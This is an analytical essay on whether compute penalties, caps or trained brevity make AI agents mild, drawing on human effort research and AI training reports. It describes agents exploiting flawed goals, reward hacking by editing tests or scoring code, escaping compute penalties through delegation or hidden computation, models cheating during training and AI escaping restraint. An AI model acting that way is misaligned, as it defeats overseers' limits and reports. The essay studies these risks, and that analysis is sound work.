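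Suppose a manager could reduce complaints by closing the accounts of customers who complain. The benefit to the manager's career would be worth 5 units, but subtracting 8 for guilt and 2 for effort would leave a total of −5. If software did the work, the total would still be −3. But if a large bonus raised the career value to 12, the total would be 2 even with the effort included.

Norms could explain why people do what everyone else is doing. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions…*, proposes that the brain rewards people when others approve of them or when they imagine that approval. He argues that this leads almost everyone to take pride in following norms, even when nobody is watching, and to be willing to punish those who break them. He offers this explanation for why people avoid ruthless power-seeking, and rejects the idea that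 they just aren't smart enough for it. Byrnes supports his proposal mainly with everyday examples, so it remains a hypothesis. It also doesn't always predict mildness, because people who want approval may become more ambitious in a community that admires ambition.

Norms explain some restraint that a dislike of effort can't. Stealing may take less work than earning the same money, yet most people don't steal. A dislike of effort may even weaken this restraint, which could be why Eisenberger's students cheated less after practising on difficult problems.

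Someone who lacks the means to gain power can look like someone who lacks the motivation. Henage sets ability aside by comparing people with an AI of equal intelligence, but gaining power also takes money, allies and luck. Kruglanski and colleagues point out that people's belief in their own ability affects whether they start, while their actual ability affects whether they succeed. Suppose someone values ruling a country at 1,000 units, has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and faces an effort cost of 5 units. The expected gain is 0.1 units, so trying isn't worthwhile even if the effort cost falls to 0.5. If the chance rises to one in 100, the expected gain is 10 units, and trying is worthwhile at the original effort cost.

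Ability also limits how well people reason when they try. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2021) raised the pay for reasoning tasks 100-fold, to more than a month's income. People took 40% longer to answer but did only slightly better or no better.

### Ambition and delegation

Studying very ambitious people could show whether the cost of effort is what keeps everyone else mild. *Living on the Edge* (Moskalenko and Kruglanski, 2025) describes how Newton neglected his health for science, how Steve Jobs's obsession with his products strained his relationships, and how Gandhi endured hunger and prison. It argues that a single goal had crowded out their other needs. If so, such people may find effort as unpleasant as anyone else does but care more about the result.

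These biographies show that a strong enough aim can lead people to make great personal sacrifices, but they don't show how unpleasant these people found mental effort. Some ambitious people may find it less unpleasant than others do, since people with more self-control tend to avoid demanding tasks less. Researchers could use effort discounting to compare company founders with people of similar ability and wealth in ordinary jobs. If the founders gave up just as much money to avoid the 4-back, their ambition probably wouldn't be explained by finding effort less unpleasant.

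Delegation separates the explanations in another way, because it removes most of the work while leaving a person's values and aims in place. A ruler who orders an army to seize a neighbour's land may spend less effort on the order than a clerk spends on a tax form. Effort cost would hardly restrain such a ruler, though conscience or fear of defeat might. (A dislike of work also gives people a reason to find someone else to do it.)

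Software can have a similar effect on ordinary decisions. Schulze and colleagues note that tools such as large language models can take over some of the thinking, though they may also make people overconfident. A shopper whose software compares every laptop on sale will probably buy a better one, but has no new reason to want more laptops.

To test this, researchers could give some employees an assistant for several months and record how many options they consider and how ambitious their targets are. If effort had limited only their search, they should consider more options without raising their targets. A gradual rise in targets would fit Simon's suggestion that easy success makes people want more. But targets might also rise because managers start to expect more, so the researchers would need to ask the employees what they themselves wanted.

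## Would charging an AI agent for computation make it mild?

People search less when searching is hard work. A compute penalty could give an AI agent a similar reason to stop early. Kinniment's forum post *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, which she calls rough and exploratory, describes how such a penalty might make an agent mild.

Her argument starts from the fact that an AI agent runs on physical chips, so its thinking is part of the world it acts on. She calls such an agent embedded. Its objective can refer to its own thinking as well as to customers or complaints. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce complaints while using little computation. Looking for a better plan takes computation, so the agent should keep looking only while the likely improvement is worth more than the extra computation.

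### The ticket machine

Kinniment illustrates this with a slot machine that prints tickets. Each ticket shows a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. A player can buy as many tickets as they like, but can cash in only the one with the highest number. Each ticket stands for a plan, and its number stands for how well the plan would do. The price of a ticket stands for the penalty on thinking of and evaluating one more plan.

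Suppose the player's best ticket so far is worth *u* and another costs *c*. The next ticket has a probability of 1 − *u* of being better. If it is better, its value will on average be halfway between *u* and 1, an improvement of (1 − *u*)/2. The expected gain from buying it is therefore

(1 − *u*) × (1 − *u*)/2 = (1 − *u*)²/2.

The player should stop when this is no more than *c*, which happens when

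*u* ≥ 1 − √(2*c*).

The player only needs to look one ticket ahead because their best ticket so far never gets worse. If the next ticket isn't worth its price, later ones won't be either, since they will have to beat a ticket at least as good.

If a ticket costs 0.02, the threshold is 1 − √0.04 = 0.80. One ticket in five reaches it, so the player buys five on average. The ticket they cash in is worth 0.90 on average and the five cost 0.10, which leaves an average gain of 0.80. If a ticket costs more than 0.50, the player shouldn't buy any.

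An agent that follows this rule maximizes its score, including the penalty, by satisficing over plans. Kinniment suggests that it might therefore stay mild even if it could rewrite itself, because its way of choosing already serves its objective. The penalty also discourages an agent from repeatedly trying to make itself more certain of meeting a target. If meeting the target is worth 1, raising the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 gains only 0.0009, which is less than a penalty of 0.02 for considering one more plan.

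The rule is well known from research on when to stop searching, which often uses a house seller like Simon's. *Optimally Stopped Optimization* (2016) shows that the rule is the same whether or not the seller can go back to an earlier offer. The length of the search can vary a lot, though. *The Duration of Optimal Stopping Problems* (2018) calculates that when each offer costs the seller 0.01, the search takes about seven offers on average, with a median of five. At 0.02, the search takes more than 20 offers about 1% of the time, so a penalty makes long searches rare but doesn't rule them out.

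### When more is at stake

Now suppose that every ticket pays 100 times as much but still costs 0.02. The price is then 0.0002 of the top prize, so the threshold rises to 1 − √0.0004 = 0.98 of the top prize, and reaching it takes 50 tickets on average. In general, if the top prize is *S* and a ticket costs *c*, the threshold is 1 − √(2*c*/*S*) of the top prize, and reaching it takes √(*S*/(2*c*)) tickets on average.

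For the company with too many complaints, a longer search is more dangerous. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 exploits the error in the goal, for example by hiding the complaint form, and that these plans have the highest scores. With a threshold of 0.80, a fifth of all plans are good enough, so the chance that the agent settles on an exploit is 0.001/0.2, or 0.5%. This chance rises with the stakes:

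| Value of a perfect plan | Threshold, as a share of that value | Plans considered on average | Chance of choosing an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.98 | 50 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.998 | 500 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9998 | 5,000 | 100% |

The agent is mildest when the stakes are low, which is when mildness matters least. Human effort costs have the same weakness, since in the EVC example a large enough reward always justified the highest level of control. Better technology also weakens the penalty. If a new model can evaluate 100 plans with the computation previously needed to evaluate one, the threshold rises to 0.98 even though the stakes haven't changed.

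The ticket machine example may also overstate how well the penalty works, because no ticket can be worth more than 1. *BEACON* (2025), which applies the theory of optimal search to sampling answers from language models, notes that the threshold is higher when very large values are more common. The next table compares three distributions of plan values, each with an average of 0.5. The penalty for considering a plan is 0.02.

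| How common are better plans? | Plans considered on average | Plans considered if payoffs are 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Each extra 0.35 in value halves the share of plans that reach it | 25 | 2,500 |
| Each doubling in value leaves a quarter of the plans | 156 | About 1.6 million |

Plans for gaining money or influence may best fit the last row, since most achieve little and a few achieve an enormous amount. If so, a penalty that keeps an agent mild on small tasks would hardly restrain it on large ones.

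One remedy is to charge a percentage of the payoff instead of a fixed amount. If each ticket took 2% of whatever the player finally won, the player would stop on reaching about 0.82 of the top prize, after five or six tickets on average, however large the prize was. Similarly, in Henage's proposal for a lazy AI, half the utility the AI could still gain at any time would depend on not working above a certain level for the next hour. But a percentage charge causes a problem when an agent expects a loss. If each extra thought shrinks the loss by 2%, the agent has a reason to keep thinking, so the designer would have to make sure that scores never fell below zero.

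Real agents may also respond badly to a penalty for searching. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested language models on tasks where each extra action reduced the final reward by a percentage. In one task, a prize was in one of several boxes, and the model could guess or give up part of the reward to check a box first. Even a small model could follow the best policy when given the odds. In more realistic tasks, such as deciding whether to look up a fact before answering, agents given the penalty but not the odds did not behave optimally, even after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

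Part of the problem was that the agents needed to know how likely they were to be right without further work. On one set of questions, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy was about 62 percentage points. Ding and colleagues used other questions to correct the confidence estimates, which reduced the gap to about 3 points. The ticket machine assumes that the agent knows how good the next plan is likely to be. An overconfident agent would stop sooner than it should under the formula and an underconfident one would continue longer, so designers can't rely on the formula to set the right penalty.

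### Thinking and acting

In the ticket machine, the penalty applies only to computation used to search for a plan. Kinniment expects that in practice this would be hard to separate from the computation needed to carry out the plan, so a penalty would probably apply to both. It would then affect which plans the agent prefers as well as how long it searches.

Suppose each unit of computation costs 0.01, and the agent has thought of two ways to reduce complaints:

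| Plan | Score on the stated goal | Computation needed to carry it out | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the billing software | 0.90 | 30 units | 0.60 |
| Hide the complaint form | 0.85 | 1 unit | 0.84 |

Because of the penalty, the agent hides the form instead of fixing the software. Hiding the form takes less work, though it serves the company worse.

The preference for short plans can also help the designer. Jon Garcia, commenting on Henage's post, imagines an AI that values smiles on human faces. It could speak kindly to people or wire up their facial muscles, and a penalty on energy would favour kind words because the wiring takes much more energy. Garcia adds that people would find simple plans easier to understand and react to. That is an advantage, but the smile example works only because the harmful plan takes more work, and some harmful plans take less, as when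 deleting a database is easier than repairing it.

A penalty on all computation would also discourage precautions. Testing code, considering whether a plan could hurt anyone and checking with the user before acting all use computation. If the objective gives too little weight to the harm these checks prevent, the agent will skip them to save computation.

Kinniment suggests limiting this side effect by designing systems so that carrying out any plan takes little computation, or about as much as carrying out any other. That might work for an agent that only answers questions, but it would be difficult for one that writes software, because a good solution may take far more work than a bad one.

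One welcome effect of penalizing all computation might be that an agent does best by switching itself off. Kinniment imagines an agent solving a series of puzzles that get harder. Once it has solved the ones it can and checked its answers, the penalty for more computation outweighs the gain, so the agent should stop. But if the puzzles are hard enough or the penalty is high enough, the agent should give up immediately. The same penalty could therefore be too weak for one task and too strong for another.

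### Work that escapes the penalty

An agent can also reduce its penalty by having something else do the thinking. Kinniment notes that it is hard to define which thinking should count toward the penalty. The penalty should cover the work when an agent hands a problem to another program, but presumably not all the thinking that people do later because of the agent's actions. For example, a report sent to 1,000 employees takes a lot of human thought to read, but few designers would want to discourage an agent from sending useful reports.

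Even within one company's system, the penalty depends on how the designer counts. Moonshot AI's Kimi team describes a model, K2.5, that can direct up to 100 subagents, which are further AI agents that each work on part of a task. To measure how long a task takes, the team uses what it calls critical steps. At each stage, it adds the main agent's steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σ (main agent's steps + steps of the slowest subagent).

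If the main agent takes one step to start 100 subagents and each takes ten steps, the total is 1,001 steps, but only 11 are critical. Counting only critical steps is a sensible way to measure waiting time, but a compute penalty based on that count would not penalize the work of the other 99 subagents.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) uses a similar measure for agents that do research, but interprets it alongside the total number of tokens and doesn't include it in the reward. Counting every token would close this loophole. It would still miss work done on another company's computers unless the designer could track that too.

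Agents may also interfere with the count of their computation. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) found that models tested on software development and AI research tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by changing the tests or the scoring code. METR, which evaluates AI models, was not testing compute penalties. But a penalty is part of a score, so an agent that can edit the code that measures its computation could raise its score in the same way. The Kimi team had a related problem when it rewarded its model for using subagents. To stop the model from starting many subagents without usefully dividing the task, the team also rewarded it for subtasks that the subagents completed.

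If the count covers only the reasoning a model writes out, it will miss any thinking the model does without writing, and the amount it misses is likely to grow. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of the tasks models can do with no written reasoning, based on the time a person needs for them. Even the slow end of its forecast reaches almost ten minutes by 2030. A penalty on all the computation a model uses would cover this unwritten thinking, so designers have a good reason to measure computation instead of text.

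### Can mildness protect itself?

Kinniment accepts that any practical penalty will have loopholes and that some of the highest-scoring plans will exploit them. But she argues that a penalty that makes the agent even slightly mild also makes it less likely to find those plans. Until the agent delegates something, it is still penalized for its thinking, so it should carry out the first good enough plan it finds. If many ordinary plans are good enough, it will probably choose one of those. She hopes this could keep the agent from exploiting the loopholes in a mediocre penalty.

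This would help most with obscure loopholes. In the ticket machine, the agent comes across plans at random, so a loophole that makes up one plan in 1,000 is unlikely to come up early. But a real agent thinks first of the plans its training makes most familiar. Starting subagents is a built-in ability of K2.5, so if their work didn't count, delegation might be the first plan such a model considered, and a mild agent would then have no reason to look further.

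Kinniment also points out that the protection depends on the penalty, just as the penalty depends on the protection. If the agent ever escapes the penalty completely, it goes back to searching for the best possible plan at its next decision. With a constant chance of escape at each step, it will almost certainly escape in the end. If the chance is 0.1% a step, the chance of at least one escape in 1,000 steps is

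1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

The chance would be 78% over 1,500 steps, the upper limit the Kimi team gives for tool calls by its swarm of agents. To keep the chance below 1% over 1,000 steps, the designer would have to reduce the chance per step to about 0.001%.

Escaping part of the penalty can also make an agent more likely to escape the rest. Suppose an agent that is penalised 0.02 per plan finds a way to hide 99% of its computation from the count. The penalty falls to 0.0002 per plan, which raises the agent's threshold from 0.80 to 0.98. If one plan in 1,000 would remove the rest of the penalty, and such plans score highest, the chance of choosing one rises from 0.5% to 5% at each decision. Kinniment warns that this kind of feedback could cause sudden changes in behaviour that are hard to anticipate.

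Restarting the agent from a clean copy after each task would stop the risk from building up across tasks, but it wouldn't stop a program the agent had already set up somewhere else. Designers could also make escape require several unlikely actions instead of one, but this would mainly delay it. Garrett Baker, another commenter on Henage's post, gives the example of an AI building a bomb in ten steps, with a 0.1% chance that any given action is the next step. The AI would need 10,000 actions on average, but it would eventually finish the bomb.

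### Would a lazy AI stay lazy?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. They reject the idea of a lazy AI in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They make several claims there and support some much better than others.

They argue that lazy people would still do large things if these were easy. They ask people who say they have no great ambitions to imagine a friendly genie that grants wishes and lists any side effects in advance, and suggest that such people would at least consider asking it to wipe out malaria. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* adds that many people who seem lazy eagerly gather resources in a board game. On their view, such people want a billion dollars but have no easy way to get it.

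This argument rests on examples, and the ticket machine supports it as far as effort is concerned. A penalty on thinking restrains an agent less as thinking gets easier or the prize gets larger. But the genie example also removes most other reasons for restraint, such as the risk of hurting someone, and most people's values favour ending malaria. Someone who would accept that wish might refuse to rule a country even if it took no effort. Most people in Bain and Bongiorno's imaginary lottery likewise did not choose the largest prize.

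A defender could therefore limit what the agent wants as well as penalizing it for computation. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs so that each additional amount of money or computing power is worth less to them than the last. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would value a 50% chance of controlling the universe as much as half the universe for certain. But if a millionth of the universe is worth 99% as much to it as the whole, it should prefer that millionth for certain to the gamble. In the ticket machine, this keeps the top prize's value to the agent low enough for the penalty to matter.

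Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a lazy mind may build a hard-working one. Someone who hates work has a strong reason to create a servant to do all of it. Even an AI that doesn't mind work very much might find building the servant about as easy as doing the job. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they say that such an AI might "cure" its own laziness if there were an easy enough way. This would undermine Kinniment's hope that her agent would stay mild if it could rewrite itself. The agent has no reason to change how it weighs effort against benefits, but it would gain from exempting its computation from the penalty.

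This argument is sound if the servant's work isn't penalized. Suppose a job would take the agent 10 units of computation, while building a servant would take 3 and the servant would use 50. Building the servant reduces the penalized computation by 7 units if only the agent's own work counts, but increases it by 43 if the servant's work counts too. The defender's best answer is therefore to penalize delegated work, but Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that nobody knows how to define or measure all of it.

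Salib (2023), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives a different reason why an AI might not build such a servant. He argues that an AI creating a more capable one faces the same danger people do, because it can't be sure the new AI will share its goals and could end up with a powerful competitor. Salib thinks self-modification carries a similar risk, because an AI's goals might change as it improves itself, and the improved version would want to keep its new goals.

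Salib's argument is strongest for a servant much more capable than its maker. It is weaker for a copy of the agent with the penalty removed, because the copy would be no more intelligent and would otherwise start with the same goals. The argument also depends on the AI thinking carefully about what its servant might do, but a mild agent could decide to make a servant before it had considered the danger.

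The claim that trained laziness would be shallow has less support. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers could train a model to act lazily and to refuse some temptations to build servants. They predict that this "surface patch" would fail by the time the AI could cure cancer. Their main reason is that pushing the world in a particular direction is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing only a little and never building anything that pushes harder. They call this a recurring lesson of research on the problem, but they don't cite that research or describe an experiment in which trained laziness wore off.

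A defender can reply that Kinniment's agent pursues a single goal throughout, a high score after a penalty for thinking is subtracted, so it doesn't need a separate rule about pushing only a little. The objection from simplicity therefore applies more to a trained habit of stopping early than to an objective that includes a penalty. But the designer would still have to get that objective into the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can reliably give an AI any particular goal with current methods, citing chatbots whose instructions had embarrassing effects their developers didn't intend. Those cases show that developers have imprecise control over behaviour, but not how well a penalty would survive as an AI became more capable.

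Yudkowsky and Soares add that companies wouldn't sell lazy AIs anyway, because customers want systems that persist with difficult work. They say that AI laboratories have already retrained lazy models to push harder, though they don't name any. This commercial pressure is plausible. Companies also pay for computation, so they have a reason to make an agent solve a problem with less thinking, but not to make it settle for a worse solution.

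## Should an AI's effort limit be a cap, a price or a trained aversion?

Designers can make an AI agent work less with a cap, a price or a trained aversion, and each resembles an account of human effort. A cap, which stops the agent after a fixed amount of work, resembles the idea that effort draws on a stock that runs out. A price is a compute penalty weighed against the value of the result, which resembles opportunity cost and the weighing of effort against reward in EVC theory. A trained aversion, which makes brevity a habit, resembles the idea that people learn the cost of effort from experience.

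A cap is the best of the three options if the limit has to hold even when the agent has a strong incentive to exceed it, because a cap doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to achieve. But it limits only how much the agent does, and a harmful plan may stay within even a low cap.

### Cutting off the work

The simplest cap stops a model's reasoning at a set number of tokens. Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* describes this cap in two models, Qwen3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. When the reasoning reaches the limit, software outside the model ends it, and the model has to answer from what it has worked out so far. To prepare Nemotron for this, Nvidia trained it on examples of reasoning cut off at random points, paired with the original answers. Qwen3 could continue from interrupted reasoning without such training.

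An agent that takes many steps needs a limit on the whole job. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token allowance for everything its model Claude does on a task, including reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Claude sees a countdown of the remaining tokens, so it can wrap up and report its progress instead of stopping halfway through an action. However, OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, describes this budget as advisory. A true cap also needs software that stops the agent regardless of how it responds to the countdown.

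A cap gives an agent no reason to use less than its full allowance. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) had models play a question-and-answer game. At its high effort setting, Gemini 3.8 Flash used 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning about a single request and hit its 64,000-token limit before it finished answering. Raising the limit didn't help, because the model reasoned for longer and used up the extra tokens.

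### Charging for each step

Kinniment, in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, points to a method from 2016 as a straightforward way to build a price. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used neural networks that could take several steps over each input. At every step, an extra output called the halting unit produced a number between 0 and 1. The network added these numbers up and stopped when the total reached 0.99. Training minimized

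loss = prediction error + *τ* × computation,

where computation is roughly the number of steps and *τ* is the price of each one.

In one test, the networks had to judge whether a list contained an odd or an even number of ones. Networks without the extra steps were wrong almost 40% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With the extra steps and a price (*τ*) of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. Graves also capped the number of steps at 100, but the trained networks stopped far sooner, so the cap was mainly a safeguard early in training. The results depended heavily on *τ*, and a good value was hard to choose unless time and errors could both be expressed in something like money.

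Some networks found a way around the price. In one version, Graves treated each halting number as the chance of stopping at that step, and charged for the expected number of steps. Suppose a network produces 0.98 at the first step, 0 at the next eight and 1 at the tenth. The total doesn't reach 0.99 until the tenth step, so the network takes all ten. But the formula gives it a 98% chance of stopping at the first step, so it pays for only

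0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18 steps.

Each network's answer was a weighted average over the steps, in which the tenth step would count for only 2%. The networks produced much larger numbers at the last step, so it still dominated the average.

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced the charge per step with a default. If *λ*ₙ is the chance of stopping at step *n* for a network that has got that far, the overall chance of stopping there is

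*p*ₙ = *λ*ₙ × (1 − *λ*₁) × … × (1 − *λ*ₙ₋₁).

Training then minimized

loss = Σ *p*ₙ × errorₙ + *β* × KL(*p*, default),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that the information account uses for human effort. A network therefore pays for stopping earlier than the default as well as for stopping later. When the default averaged ten steps, the network settled on about three for the odd-or-even test. It used about five on harder lists than it had seen in training, and still got almost all of them right.

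Both methods apply the price only during training. Afterwards, the network stops when it has learned to stop, and it would not take more steps if a correct answer became twice as valuable. An agent that still faced a price during use would take more steps, because it would compare the value of the answer with the price of the next step before taking it. One way to build such an agent is to state the price in its instructions, as Ding and colleagues did.

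### Training a habit of brevity

Language models don't learn to be brief when developers reward them only for correct answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer earns the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000. Developers can encourage brevity through reinforcement learning that subtracts a penalty for each token from the reward for success.

Suppose success is worth 1 and each token costs 0.0001. A model can write 2,000 tokens and succeed 70% of the time, or write 6,000 and succeed 80% of the time:

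| Tokens | Chance of success | Charge | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Training will favour the shorter answers, even though they are wrong more often. It would favour the longer ones only if the penalty per token were less than 0.10/4,000, or 0.000025.

In a common form of this training, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the model makes two short attempts and two long ones, and gets one of each right. The right answers score 0.80 (short) and 0.40 (long), and the wrong ones score −0.20 (short) and −0.60 (long). The average is 0.10, so training encourages both right answers, the short one more strongly. But if the model gets a hard problem wrong every time, its short attempts still score above average, so training teaches it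 to give shorter wrong answers.

*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a query-writing model with a length penalty that applied whether or not the result was good. At first the model improved while reasoning less. But as training continued, the share of answers with any written reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, and quality ended slightly lower than before training. One remedy is to apply the penalty only to correct answers. Earlier work discussed in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* found that this could make training more stable. In the example, the failed attempts would then all score zero, so training would encourage none of them.

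Developers can also vary the penalty for extra tokens with difficulty. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden and colleagues, 2025) used a larger penalty on problems that the model usually solved. This halved the model's average token use without a significant loss of performance. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the penalty on correct answers by *s*^*γ*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed and *γ* is a constant. If *γ* is 1, the penalty is nine times as large for a problem the model solves 90% of the time as for one it solves 10% of the time.

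This is a sensible way to save money, but it may be the wrong way to make an agent mild. When a problem is hard, ordinary plans mostly fail, and an agent that keeps searching is more likely to end up with a plan that exploits a mistake in the goal.

### How models learn several effort settings

Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* explains that at higher effort settings, Claude thinks longer, uses more tools and checks more of its work, while still adjusting to the problem. Anthropic calls the setting a "behavioral signal". The software usually adds the chosen setting to the model's instructions, and the model responds because its training linked those words to different amounts of work.

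*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually full account of this training. The model's instructions contain an effort number *b* from 1 to 100, and each attempt loses

min(*C*, *k*(*b*) × tokens / *L*)

points, where *L* is a reference length, *C* is the largest possible deduction and *k*(*b*) falls exponentially as *b* rises. Attempts compete only with others at the same effort number. The company sells three settings, called low, high and max, which correspond to 50, 75 and 100.

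The team explains the exponential by arguing that a model should keep reasoning until one more token raises its chance of success by only as much as the token's price. If this gain halves with every 1,000 tokens of reasoning, each halving of the price makes another 1,000 tokens worthwhile. A price that falls exponentially should therefore lengthen reasoning by about the same amount with each step up in effort. The team notes that real behaviour can differ, partly because the instruction may change how the model approaches a problem.

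The maximum deduction, *C*, matters more for mildness. If *C* were 0.50 and each token added 0.0001 to the deduction, an attempt would reach the maximum at 5,000 tokens. Further tokens would add nothing to the deduction, so an agent past that point would have no reason to stop.

Other developers combine a penalty for length with a cap. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which the effort setting fixes a token budget. An attempt that runs out of budget gets no credit for success, and among equally successful attempts, shorter ones score higher. Moonshot AI penalized going over budget more heavily when training Kimi K3. According to Raschka, on simple tasks with a checkable answer, a correct response normally earned 1 and a wrong one 0, but any response over the budget earned −1. The team trained separate versions of the model for three effort levels in each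 of three kinds of work, then trained a single model to imitate all nine.

A model can also learn effort settings by imitation alone, from examples that pair each setting with a suitable amount of reasoning. Nvidia first trained Nemotron's medium setting this way, on examples from one of OpenAI's models, then refined it with reinforcement learning.

None of this training separates honest short solutions from dishonest ones. Reflection used another model to judge whether successful programs relied on cheating, such as changing the tests, and had to keep updating the judge's criteria as the model being trained found new ways to cheat. DeepSeek's agents often tried to cheat during training, in some cases by exploiting recently disclosed security flaws. Neither company compared this with training without a length penalty, so we can't tell whether the penalty made cheating rarer, but it didn't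 prevent it.

### Four tests

| | Cap | Price | Trained aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | The limit stays the same | Restraint weakens | Restraint depends on what the model learned |
| Handing work to other systems | The limit holds if it covers their work | The agent gains from any work that isn't charged | Training favours any work it didn't count |
| Further training | The limit stays, because it is outside the model | Restraint lasts only if the new goal includes the price | The habit may fade or become stronger |
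| Loss of useful ability | Long tasks stop before they are finished | The agent gives up when more work seems not worth the cost | The model may be brief when it needs to be thorough |

**Higher stakes.** Suppose success becomes worth 10 instead of 1 in the earlier example. With a real price, the shorter answer is now worth 7 − 0.20 = 6.80 and the longer one 8 − 0.60 = 7.40, so the agent chooses the longer one. A cap of 2,000 tokens would still rule it out. A trained model has no such calculation to redo, but a few words in the prompt may change its behaviour. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on programming tasks, where it typically used 55 reasoning tokens. Prompts that encouraged deep thinking or several approaches increased this about 15-fold. The model succeeded in every run with or without these prompts, so the extra reasoning didn't improve its success rate.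 If telling the model that a task is very important has a similar effect, trained restraint would also weaken when the stakes are high.

**Handing work to other systems.** A cap of 10,000 tokens per agent doesn't limit the total if the agent can start others with the same allowance, since 100 of them could use a million tokens. A limit on money is harder to avoid because it also covers computation the agent buys from other companies, though not free services. A price has the same gaps and gives the agent a reason to look for them. A trained aversion could have this problem too. DeepSeek's penalty counts reasoning tokens, so a model could lower it by writing a short program that does a long search. Training would then reward the model for delegating work as well as for reasoning briefly.

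Retraining a model doesn't change a limit that separate software enforces, but a learned habit is much less secure. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained without the length penalty wrote longer and longer responses until their length became unstable. With a simpler reward, the responses shrank almost to nothing. The experiment shows that other parts of the reward can strongly lengthen or shorten responses when nothing constrains length. It doesn't show how quickly a habit of brevity fades, because these models hadn't already learned one.

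**Loss of useful ability.** A cap can stop a model from finishing tasks it is able to complete. *DeskCraft* (2026) tested Kimi K2.6 on professional tasks in desktop software. The model completed 17.0% of them within 25 steps and 34.3% within 100, so a 25-step cap would have lost about half of those successes. The loss might be smaller, since a model that knew it had only 25 steps could have taken a more direct route. A very high cap would have made little difference, because the model completed no more tasks after 200 steps.

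A fixed budget in training can do more lasting damage. Raschka reports that it can make a model favor short solutions so strongly that it no longer benefits from extra time. To avoid this, the Kimi team alternated between training with and without a budget, which reduced token use by 25 to 30% with little change in performance.

These results favour combining the three designs. A cap on money or total computation, enforced by software the agent can't edit, would limit the damage if the price and the trained aversion failed. Within that cap, training could discourage the agent from wasting effort on easy problems.

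### Where people and AI agents differ

People may find mental effort aversive because each person has only one mind, whereas a company can copy an AI agent and give each copy a different task. The copies compete for chips, but the company bears that cost and can buy or rent more. The agent has no reason to consider the cost unless the designer includes it in the goal.

AI agents also have no known counterpart of fatigue. In Wiehler and colleagues' experiment, a day of hard tasks made people less willing to exert themselves. A model's internal settings don't change as people use it, so it starts every task in the same state. A cap imitates only the point at which a person has no effort left, and the agent starts its next task with a full allowance. A countdown can make an agent reduce its effort more gradually, but only because the designer has trained or told the model to respond to it.

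The most important difference between people and AI models is who sets the penalty for effort. People can't simply decide to find hard thinking painless, but a developer can change a model's penalty per token before the next round of training. Companies have a financial reason to penalize tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls the number of output tokens a key determinant of the cost of running a model, and Thinking Machines, whose Inkling model has adjustable effort, says that cost and delay often limit how customers can use AI. But this reason only supports a penalty close to what the tokens cost.

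Suppose a customer pays $10 for each solved problem and a million tokens cost the company $10. The 4,000 extra tokens in the earlier example would then cost 4 cents, while the higher chance of success would bring in an extra $1 on average. As a fraction of what a solved problem earns, each token costs 0.000001, a hundredth of the penalty that made the model prefer the shorter answer. Keeping that preference would lose the company almost a dollar per problem, and a competitor that gave its own model a lower penalty would solve more problems.

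## Do effort controls make today's AI agents act more mildly?

Many current models have an effort setting, so researchers can run the same agent on the same task at low and high effort and compare what it does. They usually measure the model's effort by counting the tokens in its written reasoning. In people, how demanding a task is, how much effort they exert, how effortful it feels and how strongly they want to avoid that effort can vary separately, so it matters which of these a token count resembles.

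### What token counts measure

Models tend to write the most on the problems that take people longest. The main evidence is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (PNAS, November 2025), in which people and models solved seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers timed people's answers but counted tokens for the models, because a model's processing time depends more on its hardware than on the problem. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles took the most of both.

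Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that DeepSeek-R1's token counts correlated with people's response times at 0.97 across types of problem and at an average of 0.57 within a type. Token counts therefore distinguish very well between easy and hard types of problem, but they account for only about a third of the variation in people's times on problems of the same type.

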